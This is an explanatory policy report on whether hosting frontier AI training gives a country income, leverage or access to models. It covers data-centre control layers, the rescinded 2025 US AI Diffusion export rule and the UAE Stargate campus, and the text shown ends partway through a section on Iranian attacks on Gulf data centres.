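# What a Country Gains by Hosting Frontier AI Training, and Whether It Secures Access to Advanced Models

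## What hosting frontier training involves and what a host expects from it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers, the companies that make these models, train and run them in data centres, which are buildings full of linked chips. The largest data centres now draw over a gigawatt of power, which the research group Epoch AI estimates is enough for a city the size of San Diego. Governments in Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia compete to host these sites. A host country usually hopes to gain income, dependable access to the models, and bargaining power over those who depend on the site.

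The country that hosts training is often different from the developer's home state, meaning the state whose law binds the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, are American companies, and US law binds them whether their chips are in Texas or Abu Dhabi. Much of the confusion about the value of hosting comes from crediting the host with powers that belong to the home state.

### Training, inference and weights

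A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training is the computation that finds good values for the weights. The chips run the model on a batch of text, measure how far its predictions were from the words that came next, and adjust each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A frontier run repeats this process on new batches for weeks or months across many thousands of chips. The chips must constantly combine their corrections, so they are normally placed close together and connected by very fast links. Later stages use graded tasks instead of plain text, but they also produce a file of weights.

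Inference means running a trained model. Chips load the model's weights, take in a request and compute the reply piece by piece. A small group of chips can hold a complete copy of a model, so a developer can spread inference over many sites.

A training site can be thousands of kilometres from any customer because no user is waiting for a reply. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the Washington research institute Brookings, treats training as far less tied to location than inference, where a nearby site shortens the delay and saves bandwidth. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a request that crosses 6,000 kilometres and its reply spend about 60 milliseconds in transit. Someone waiting half a minute for a model to reason through a contract will not notice that delay, but a factory robot may not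 tolerate it. TeleGeography's *Why AI Inferencing Demands a New Network Geography* describes zones with delays of under one millisecond for 50 miles of fibre and under two milliseconds for 100 miles.

In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) judge that delay is not a significant factor in most AI use today, though they expect it to matter more as self-driving cars and live translation spread. They also point to privacy and data-sovereignty laws that require some processing to take place domestically. For now, those laws may well be a stronger reason than delay to run inference near users.

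A country with many customers nearby has an advantage over remote rivals in hosting inference, but for training it competes with every place that has land, electricity and a willing government. The developer's top priority in choosing among those places is speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States worth about $10 billion over its life. In their model, a one-year delay cost $543 million, and a doubling of electricity prices cost $441 million. The quickest countries in their comparison, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, took about 22 and 24 months from project approval to running chips, not counting any delay from the war in Iran.

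Sites often do both training and inference, and the balance between them is uncertain. Brookings collects conflicting estimates. The International Energy Agency says AI's energy use has already shifted from training to inference, McKinsey expects inference to overtake training from 2027, and the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI found the trend unclear in August 2025. A government that announces a "training" campus may therefore host mostly inference, which would change the site's value to it.

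### Who controls which part of a data centre

A single site can involve half a dozen parties. The table sets out the usual arrangement, from the ground up.

| Layer | Who usually controls it | What that control allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land and power | Host government, local authorities, grid company | Grant, delay or refuse permits and connections; cut the supply |
| Building | Property or data-centre company, or the cloud company itself | Lease the halls, run the cooling, set physical security |
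| Chips | The cloud company that bought them, within the terms of any export licence | Decide which customer gets machine time |
| Operation | A cloud company, often the owner of the chips | Admit or shut out a customer; keep records of use |
| Weights | The developer | Copy, move, encrypt or delete the model |
| Permission to use the model | The developer, within its home state's law | Offer, restrict or withdraw the service |

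At Abilene in Texas, for example, Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of a site that serves OpenAI, with computing power equal to about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips. At New Carlisle in Indiana, Amazon owns the site and Anthropic uses it. Such arrangements are normal for OpenAI and Anthropic, which still rented most of their computing capacity from cloud companies in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). The division between owner and user has little political meaning here, since all four companies are under US law. If the same arrangement were in another country, the host would hold the items in the top two rows of the table, while the developer and its home state would keep those in the bottom two. Control of the chips and their operation would depend on which country's company runs the site.

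International law allows both a host country and a company's home country to claim jurisdiction over the company. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, distinguish the territorial principle, by which a state governs conduct on its soil, from the nationality principle, by which it governs its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data held abroad. Richardson and colleagues add that when the two claims conflict, the outcome depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between the states.

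The host country can tax the site, inspect it and write data rules for it. Brookings warns American readers that it can also order a company to disclose data or change how it operates. In the extreme case, it could seize the machines. It would then have the chips, and the model weights if it found them unencrypted, but it could hardly expect to get more chips or newer models afterwards.

### How long a finished model stays put

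Training location gives a host very little physical hold on the result. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) from a Beijing company, has 2.8 trillion parameters, each of them one number in the file. At one byte per parameter that makes 2.8 terabytes, or 22.4 trillion bits. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second moves them in

22,400 gigabits ÷ 100 gigabits per second = 224 seconds,

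which is under four minutes. Moonshot in fact stores the weights at roughly four bits each, which halves the time. If the link ran at a tenth of its rated speed, the one-byte version would still be gone in 38 minutes.

Published file sizes match this arithmetic. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open release of six models and everything used to build them, has 375 billion parameters and takes up 758 gigabytes, or about two bytes per parameter. The same link could transfer that model in a minute and all 21.6 terabytes of the release's training data in 29 minutes.

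A host that wanted to hold a model back would therefore have to act before the training run ended. Even then, if the power went off, the developer could resume on another cluster from the last checkpoint. Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved at intermediate stages; *K2-Horizon* lists 68 for its largest model. An exact restart also requires the optimiser's running record, which can make a checkpoint several times the size of the weights alone, but transferring it would still take only minutes or hours.

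A developer can copy a trained model out of the host country in minutes, but it still needs a cluster to train the next one. Frontier models go out of date within months, and each new training run requires thousands of linked chips and hundreds of megawatts. A developer that loses a site cannot build a replacement in much under two years, even in the fastest countries. Any physical leverage a host has is therefore over future computing time, and its strength depends on how much spare capacity the developer can find elsewhere.

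### What a host expects, and what would show that it got it

Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the boldest case for bargaining power, comparing hosts with the oil exporters of OPEC. They argue that a host with even a single-digit share of the world's AI capacity could do real harm if it could credibly threaten to take that capacity offline. Brookings raises the same possibility as a concern for the United States, warning that host states could gain leverage over US decisions that would be hard to undo. The oil comparison works for machine time, which customers use up and must buy again, but it fails for models, because a developer keeps a model after training it in a host country. Both papers also rely on what could happen. Better evidence would be a case in which a developer or its home state made concessions to keep a site, on terms that a similar country without one did not get. If instead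 the host had to accept limits on whom it could serve, or drop certain foreign suppliers, to win the site, then the developer or its home state had the leverage. The campus planned in the United Arab Emirates, the largest outside the United States, is the obvious case to examine. Timing also matters, since according to an old theory of foreign investment, a host's bargaining position improves once the investor has sunk its money into the project.

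Income is easier to measure and easier to exaggerate. Governments tend to announce the value of the investment, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that computing equipment makes up the large majority of a data centre's capital cost. Most hosts import that equipment, so the money goes to its makers. The host keeps tax after exemptions, wages (mostly during construction), rent, and payment for electricity. From this it must subtract the cost of new grid connections and whatever other buyers would have paid for the same power. If the result is positive, the host has gained something even if it never gets its way in a dispute with a developer.

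Testing whether hosting secures access to frontier models requires comparing host countries with countries that have no training sites. If people in both can use a model, the host's access isn't evidence that hosting helped. There would be evidence for a benefit if a host received a model sooner because of its site, or kept one when other foreign users lost it. If hosts lost service along with everyone else, or countries without training sites negotiated equally good terms, that would count against it.

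"Access" also covers arrangements of very different strength, which can be sorted into four grades. The weakest is ordinary paid use, in which a customer sends requests to servers that the developer controls. The developer can change the terms or end the service, and a government can force it to do so. Axon Partners Group's *The Sovereignty Paradox* recounts how a US export-control order in 2026 made Anthropic switch off its two most capable models for users worldwide. The next grade is early use, in which a government body gets a model before the public does, usually to test it. The body learns what is coming but has no assurance of keeping the model.

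Contractually guaranteed use goes further, because the developer promises capacity or continuity for a set term and owes a remedy if it fails. The promise binds the company but not its home government. If that government forbids the export, the developer cannot lawfully deliver, and the customer may end up with compensation but no model. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) draw a parallel with air power, where a country that flies from another nation's airfield can have its access cut off.

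The strongest grade is weights run under national control, on chips that a state's own people operate under its own law. No one abroad can then switch the model off. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues observe that a locally run version falls behind without continuing access to the provider, and replacement chips still come from foreign suppliers. Many companies sell "sovereign AI" products that they say come close to this grade. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, surveyed those of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and found that they increase domestic control but often change the form of the customer's dependence on the supplier. A buyer should ask who holds the weights and who can stop the service.

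A country can reach this strongest grade without hosting any training. Moonshot put Kimi K3's weights online on 27 July 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*), and any state with suitable chips could download and run them. K3 is somewhat weaker than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which it trailed by between 1.5 and 5.4 points on six of nine coding tests in Moonshot's own comparison. A country that hosts the training of a closed model has only ordinary paid use of it unless it has negotiated for more.

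### Where the compute stands and who runs it

"Compute" is the usual shorthand for computing capacity. The best-known count of it by country comes from Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*. They ask how much AI compute a country has on its territory, which nationality of company owns the data centres, and which nationality of company supplies the chips. Their census covers nine leading cloud providers, with about 70 per cent of the world market. It counts cloud regions, which are clusters of large, interconnected data centres. Of 225 regions, 132 had AI chips, and these lay in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Twenty-four of the countries had chips suited to training and the other nine had chips suited only to inference. (Press reports differ slightly on the total: The Decoder gives 32.)

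Of the 132 regions, 26 were in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. But American companies ran 87 of them, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder. American companies therefore ran at least 61 of the 106 regions outside the United States, even if they ran all 26 inside it. Non-European companies ran at least 21 of the EU's 27.

The count of 24 countries with training compute does not show how many countries could host a frontier run. According to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which describes the same counting method, the count records whether a type of chip is available at a location, not how many chips are there. It also leaves out private clusters, which include some of the largest training sites.

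AI computing is far more concentrated when measured by capacity. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the AI computing clusters known to Epoch AI, and China had 15 per cent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union below 5 per cent. Epoch AI's current list of large AI data centres covers 99 sites with a total of 15.7 gigawatts of computing power. Most of the sites, including the five largest, are in the United States, even though Epoch AI (2026) sets a lower size threshold for foreign sites to keep its coverage balanced. The list is incomplete, and about one in five of its power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4, but errors of that size would not change the ranking of countries. Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's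 AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

The review by Richardson and colleagues provides the fullest evidence on who runs the data centres that other countries host. They searched for projects in 193 countries by putting a standard question to an AI search tool, then checked every entry by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. The data end in the third quarter of 2024. Where they could, they recorded which company ran each site or provided its cloud service. They weighted the projects by investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, which few owners disclose.

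| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company (outside the US and China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies accounted for fewer than a fifth of the projects but about half of the money (48 per cent), and more than half where AI was the stated purpose. The 48 per cent may be too low, since it leaves out any American companies among the unidentified operators. Among investments with a known operator, the US share was about 75 per cent. China is probably under-counted, as its projects disclose little. The search question asked about "sovereign compute projects", which must favour schemes that governments had advertised over ordinary commercial sites. Planned projects also do not always get built. Of the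 775 projects, 12 per cent had reported setbacks such as delays or cancellations, and the rate was 30 per cent in Malaysia, 27 per cent in Ireland and 25 per cent in France.

Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could reach through one principle or the other. They take 54 per cent as the share on American soil and add the American-run part of the rest: 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76. Replacing the 48 per cent with the AI figure of 56 per cent gives 0.80. The 54 per cent, however, describes large data centres in general. If the United States has three-quarters of AI compute and China has 15 per cent, and the 56 per cent applies only to the remaining tenth, the result is about 0.81. The estimate therefore stays near four-fifths when the inputs change, but it measures legal claims, which a host may contest.

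The remaining fifth may still be subject to US control, because US export law can apply to American-designed chips whichever company runs the data center. Richardson and colleagues found such chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify.

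## The 2025 US rule that set where chips and model weights could go

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration tried to regulate how much AI computing each country could host. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country, with exceptions by country and by company. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. The rule is still worth studying because it directly answered a question that matters to every host, which is whether a model trained abroad on American chips stays under American control.

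### Three groups of countries

Eighteen allies kept nearly free access to chips. They were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and ten members of the European Union (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). A company based in one of the 18 could buy chips without a licence once it certified that it would not pass the chips on to outsiders or rent them out for outsiders' frontier training. The existing near-total ban remained for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

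All other countries went into a middle group of about 120, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025). The group included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Yemen. The list also split the European Union, leaving 17 of its members outside the allied group.

The rule measured chips by "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, converts the limits into Nvidia H100s, which works out to about 15,800 points per chip. At that rate, the limits for a middle-group country were as follows:

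| Route into a middle-group country | Limit in points | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small purchases without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, all buyers in the country together, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same, if the government gave Washington security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | up to 99,800 |
| One certified company, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
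| One certified company, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| One certified company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

To be certified, a company had to satisfy four US departments and meet detailed security standards. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* points out that it also had to submit a plan for keeping Chinese equipment out of its data centres. Several certified companies could operate in one country, and their chips did not count against that country's cap.

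American and allied cloud companies could apply for a broader certification that let them build almost anywhere outside the embargoed group. In return, each had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in the United States and the 18 allies, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one other country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

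### How large a cluster a middle-group country could have hosted

Harithas names xAI's Colossus in Memphis as the largest American cluster of 2024. According to the press report Harithas links to, Colossus had 100,000 H100s and a planned expansion to 200,000 chips, so 200,000 is a reasonable figure for a frontier training cluster in 2025. For 2026, the best comparison is the Abilene site, with about a million H100-equivalents, though OpenAI might not use all of it for a single training run.

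A country that relied on ordinary licences could have put its whole allowance of 49,900 H100s in one building, which would have been a quarter the size of the 2025 cluster and a twentieth the size of Abilene. A certified company could have reached half the size of the 2025 cluster by the end of 2025, and 27 per cent of the size of Abilene by the end of 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security deliberately set the company limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it expected the most advanced models to need. The limit for the end of 2026 therefore implies that it expected the frontier to need about 270,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the limit for 2027 implies about 320,000 a year later. Abilene is three times that size. If Abilene is any guide, the rule would have left certified companies well over a year behind the frontier.

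The national cap limited computing performance, so as chips improved it would have allowed fewer of them but the same computing power. Harithas warns of the drop in chip numbers, from about 50,000 H100s to 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 13,000 GB300s. Capped countries would still have lost ground relative to others, because clusters elsewhere would have grown while the cap stayed fixed until the end of 2027.

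A large American cloud company could have brought in more, but only in proportion to its own size. To put a site like Abilene in one middle-group country under the 7 per cent limit, it would have needed a worldwide total of

1,000,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 14.3 million H100-equivalents.

Harithas cites a projection that all American AI labs and large cloud companies together would deploy 14.3 million AI chips of various kinds in the United States by the end of 2025, a total that no single company came close to.

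### Whether a model trained abroad stays under US control

The rule also created a new entry on the US list of controlled items, numbered 4E091, for the weights of AI models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. (An operation here is one addition or multiplication.) GPT-4 and its rivals of early 2024 were around 10²⁵, according to Harithas. The rule's technical notes show how to count. For each item of training data, a simple network performs two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out the corrections, so the total is six times the number of parameters times the number of items. A model with a trillion parameters, all of them active at every step, would cross the line after

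10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 17 trillion items,

each item being a word or part of a word. Fine-tuning counted towards the total. So, in some cases, did the computation behind another model whose output the developer had used as training data.

The control did not cover weights that a developer had published, or closed models trained with no more operations than it would take to match the best published model. The threshold would therefore have risen as open-weight models improved. The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 would presumably have exempted many closed models above the original threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

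The chip caps would not have kept middle-group countries below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. If a run achieves 40 per cent of that, 49,900 chips perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach 10²⁶ in 58 days. A country at its cap could have trained a model that fell under the new control, so the legal status of the model's weights would have been important.

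The bureau dealt with this through a "foreign direct product" rule, which extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology. Such a rule could cover, for example, a closed model that an Emirati company trains in Abu Dhabi on Nvidia chips made in Taiwan.

1. US law already covered certain advanced chips made abroad if they were the direct product of listed American technology or software, or came from a factory that was. The Framework extended this coverage from a list of restricted destinations to the whole world, so it takes in the chips in Abu Dhabi.
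2. The new provision treats the data centre as a "plant" outside the United States, its chips and servers as "major components" of that plant, and the weights as the plant's product.
3. If the model took at least 10²⁶ operations and neither exclusion applies, its weights belong under entry 4E091.
4. The provision applies to weights bound for any location worldwide, so the destination makes no difference.

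The weights are then subject to US export law, although no American company trained, owns or stores the model. Further training on other chips does not change this, but the law does not apply if the weights are published or if the model is trained from the start on chips that US law does not cover.

The rule did not always require a licence for models subject to US law. As the rule was written, the Emirati company could have kept the model and run it. It could also have sent the weights to a French company, since firms based in allied countries were exempt if they stored weights securely. But it would have needed a licence to give them to anyone based outside the allied group, even inside the Emirates, and the bureau's policy was to presume refusal. An American developer would have faced the same obstacle in giving weights to an Emirati ministry. A middle-group country therefore could not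 obtain a developer's closed frontier model by hosting a site, however good its relations with the developer were.

The Bureau of Industry and Security placed no new restrictions on ordinary paid use of models through apps or programming interfaces, and presented this access as the way for the rest of the world to benefit from advanced models. The rule therefore treated countries the same for this kind of access, whether or not they hosted a training campus.

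### The objections and the defence

Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, describes foreign reactions to the rule. Poland's deputy prime minister called the country's exclusion from the allied group "incomprehensible". Israel convened an emergency panel, and India signalled that it would object. The European Commission argued that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Egan says that even countries with no plans for large clusters resented the limit on their technical sovereignty.

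Industry complained that the rule would send customers to China. Oracle suggested renaming it the "Export Control Framework for the Advancement of Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, and SMIC". Oracle had a direct interest, since Harithas reckons that its planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have broken the 7 per cent limit. But Harithas, who had no such stake, also thought the rule might backfire. The rule did not control models once they were published, which gave middle-group countries a reason to build on open-weight models, and China supplied more of those than any other country.

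The bureau defended the rule by noting that weights cannot be recovered once a thief has copied them. It therefore wanted the strongest models stored abroad only under strict security, and the clusters that train them built where the risk of theft or diversion was low. It also pointed to reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy restricted chips. Rhodium Group reports that defenders of the company shares added that the shares merely reflected the industry as it stood. On this view, the rule would have taken little from anyone in 2025 and mainly steered what companies built next.

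That defence is fair for most of the 120 countries, which had no large clusters and no prospect of any, but it is much weaker for the few that had either. Malaysia was on course to become the third-largest data-centre country by 2026, according to Harithas, and Brazil had a proposal for a 4.75-gigawatt campus, yet both got the same national cap as Yemen. The text of the rule shows no sign that a large pipeline of data centres gave a country bargaining power over Washington. A country's treatment depended on whether Washington trusted it, and a company that wanted more chips had to give up Chinese suppliers.

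Harithas also expected the rule to change who ran the sites. Data-centre owners in the middle group have heavy debts and cannot leave halls empty while they wait for a national certification. They would probably have leased the space to American or allied cloud companies that already had the broader certification. The host country would have kept the land, the power contract and the building, but foreign companies would have chosen the customers.

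### The rescission and the argument over building abroad

In May 2025 the bureau told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the bureau also promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement rule. The United States immediately made bilateral arrangements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Emirati deal reportedly allowed imports of 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, at least ten times what the cap would have allowed over three years. Rhodium Group had predicted early in 2025 that the new administration would prefer deals with individual countries to fixed groups and ratios.

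Washington remained divided after the policy change over whether American companies should build their largest sites abroad. Egan argues for spreading US infrastructure, and bases much of the argument on the history of 5G, the mobile-network standard. Huawei took an early lead in 5G, and it still makes about 30 per cent of the world's telecoms equipment despite a long American campaign against it. Rural American carriers were still removing Chinese equipment in late 2024, when Congress approved another $3 billion to help them. Egan wants American data centres in place abroad before Chinese ones arrive, so that other countries build their AI services on American systems and have less reason to seek an alternative. A practical argument for building abroad is that a new data centre in Virginia waits four to seven years for a grid connection.

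The opposing case is that frontier clusters and weights are strategic assets that should stay at home. The bureau had argued that every export of an advanced model, or of the means to make one, adds some risk of theft, even when the buyer is a vetted company in an allied country. A host country might also align itself with a rival. Egan concedes much of this. When the Emirati company G42 gave up its Chinese investments to win American chips, the investments reportedly went to another fund controlled by the same official. Egan also writes that if power shortages push American developers to build overseas, the move could erode the advantage that the policy is meant to protect.

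Egan proposes dividing computing capacity into two levels. Frontier training would stay in the United States and its closest allies, starting with Australia and the United Kingdom, and other countries would get "subfrontier" capacity. This is close to what the Framework tried to do, but with negotiation instead of fixed caps. The two levels would be hard to keep separate. Egan cites an estimate that training a leading model may take 5 gigawatts by 2030, but also supports the partnership behind a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. By that estimate, the campus would not be subfrontier at full size.

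The two camps also differ over how soon China could offer a substitute. In early 2025 it could offer little. Rhodium Group found that none of Huawei's data centres abroad had the hardware for AI work, and Harithas put Chinese chips one or two generations behind Nvidia's. A country that Washington refused would have had no comparable supplier, which favoured restriction in the short run. Egan's argument is about the following years, when Chinese supply might have grown and countries might remember that Washington had refused them.

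### What survived

The rescission removed the caps, the company shares and the special control on weights, but left the older chip controls in place. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) lists the December 2024 chip rules, which have their own foreign direct product provisions, and a second January 2025 rule as measures separate from the Framework. The effect of the rescission varied by host because, under the earlier controls, buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia already needed a licence for any advanced chip, while much of the middle group needed none. Malaysia could go back to buying freely, but the Emirates still had to reach a deal with the US to get its approval.

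The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also remained. It lets the Commerce Department add items to the control list and require licences for them without seeking public comment first. The US government used its remaining export-control powers against two Anthropic models in June 2026, and in November 2026 it introduced a licensing rule for chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. A similar control on weights trained in other countries would need no new law, so a host planning a campus for the 2030s cannot rule out a return to controls like those of January 2025.

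## The United Arab Emirates: the largest AI campus planned outside the United States

In May 2025, the Trump administration dropped the country caps and agreed to a project in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) far larger than the caps would have allowed. The two countries' presidents unveiled it in Abu Dhabi on 15 May. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a campus of 10 square miles with 5 gigawatts of capacity. The US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, the agreement behind the project, reserves the computing for American cloud companies and other approved providers.

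The builder is G42, an Emirati AI company. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, so it makes little sense to separate the company's interests from the state's. A week after the unveiling, OpenAI said it would be the main user of the first part. Its announcement, *Introducing Stargate UAE*, describes a 1-gigawatt cluster on the campus, with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners. Stargate is OpenAI's programme for building very large data centres, most of them in the United States. The announcement also commits the UAE to investing in Stargate sites in the United States.

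### What stands on the site

In early December 2026 the campus was not yet running any AI chips for customers. G42's subsidiary Khazna Data Centers had just finished the two buildings that will supply the first 200 megawatts, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. It was starting to test their power, cooling and controls before full use. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) adds that Khazna was about to hand over a separate 100-megawatt site in the emirate of Ajman.

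Epoch AI's directory entry *OpenAI Stargate UAE* has the best estimates of what the cluster will contain. It combines satellite images, company statements and the expected supply of chips.

| Stage | Power for computing | H100-equivalents | Capital cost | Expected date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First two buildings | 200 MW | 253,000 | $7.6 billion | December 2026 |
| All of Stargate UAE | 1,000 MW | 2.02 million | $37.9 billion | Early 2028 |
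| Whole campus | 5,000 MW | No estimate | No estimate | No date |

The first two buildings would have about a quarter of the computing power of the Abilene site in Texas. The remaining 800 megawatts would have about 1.7 times as much computing power per megawatt, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Reuters puts the cost of the whole cluster at $30 billion, a fifth below Epoch AI's figure.

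The date for the full gigawatt looks optimistic. Epoch AI assumed that construction of eight more buildings would start at staggered dates from December 2025, and that each would take about 18 months. But the newest satellite image in its entry, from November 2025, shows no clear sign of a third building, and a year later Khazna was only mobilising for the next phase. If most of the remaining buildings start in early 2027 and take as long as the first two, the cluster will reach a gigawatt in the second half of 2028.

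Powering the campus is a larger commitment for the UAE than it would be for the United States. At full size, the campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current electricity demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The first 200 megawatts would equal about 1 per cent of that demand.

### Training or inference

The founding documents describe a site for inference. The U.S. Department of Commerce promises "latency-friendly services" to the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, and OpenAI uses the same radius. A signal takes about 32 milliseconds to make the round trip over that distance in optical fibre. Such a short delay is a selling point for inference but not for training. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, has likewise described the finished cluster as a way to connect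 every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

OpenAI does not mention training in its announcement. It describes Stargate in general as "frontier-scale compute capacity" in the service of artificial general intelligence, which could include training, but the uses it lists for the UAE are in government, energy, healthcare, education and transport.

The hardware could certainly train a model. With H100s again running at 40 per cent of their full speed, the first two buildings would deliver

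253,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 10²⁰ operations per second,

and would need about 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the rescinded rule's threshold for controlling weights. OpenAI could also use the site for smaller jobs, such as fine-tuning a model for Arabic. The obstacles to a frontier run are political. Some officials in Washington already objected to building so large a site in a country where China has extensive business ties, and a training run would put OpenAI's newest weights there before anyone else had them.

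The UAE is therefore a test of hosting AI computing on a very large scale. OpenAI may train frontier models there, but no published document commits it to do so. The difference between hosting training and hosting inference may matter less for bargaining power than it seems. A developer that loses an inference site immediately loses service to paying customers, though it can move the work to any other site with spare chips.

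### The wait for chips

G42 could build the data halls itself, but it needed US permission for the chips. The US had restricted sales of advanced chips to the Gulf since 2023 because it feared they would end up in China. The Biden administration slowed approvals while it worked on the global rule, then issued some licences towards the end of its term. Under those licences, Microsoft accumulated more than 21,000 Nvidia chips in the UAE and used them to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to Fortune (2025).

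Before President Trump's visit to the Gulf, US officials had at one point planned to approve about 100,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE. The May 2025 agreement raised this to 500,000, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), which carries a Bloomberg report. A fifth of those were for G42 and the rest for American operators, so G42's share alone equalled the earlier plan for the whole country.

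Then almost five months passed without a licence. The first licences, reported on 10 October, covered several billion dollars' worth of chips for American companies with sites in the UAE, including Oracle, but none for G42. A US official told Bloomberg that the licences came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States. Emirati officials complained about the slow pace. On 19 November the Commerce Department approved sales to G42. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* puts the limit at the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

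That was about a third of G42's planned yearly share, but more than two and a half times what the old rule would have let the entire country import over three years under ordinary licences. It would not have filled the first two buildings. By Epoch AI's measure, a GB300 does the work of roughly two and a half H100s, so using 200 megawatts would take about 100,000 GB300s.

The shortfall is relevant to who owns the chips. Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably owns them and OpenAI uses them, but it also writes that G42 "and/or Oracle" could acquire the supply. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had said that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further and told lawmakers that allies could buy chips if an approved American operator ran both the data centre and the cloud service. If G42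 owns most of the chips in Stargate UAE, it has more control than most hosts because it can in principle decide who uses them, although the licence conditions would still restrict its choice of customers.

Disagreement in Washington explains part of the delay. Some Trump officials felt that the United States had got too little for the increase to 500,000, and that the May agreement lacked detailed security conditions. Sacks replied that generous sales would keep China out of the Middle East. Huawei was trying to win Emirati customers in 2025, but it was offering only a few thousand older Ascend 910B chips, plus remote use of better systems in China. Sacks saw this as a reason to hurry, while other officials saw it as proof that the UAE had no adequate alternative to American chips. Judging by the quantities alone, those officials were right.

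The order of events also weakened the UAE's position. The theory that a host gains power once an investor has sunk money in its territory assumes that the foreigner spends first. In Abu Dhabi, work on the land began in June 2025, and G42 had partly built its first two buildings by 16 November, three days before it received its first chip licence under the agreement. This put pressure on G42, which owned the unfinished buildings.

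### The war and the redesign

The Gulf states had long marketed themselves to investors as safe. In February 2026 the United States and Israel began strikes on Iran, which retaliated with missiles and drones against neighbours that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Six months later, Amazon had still not fully restored its cloud services in the region, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

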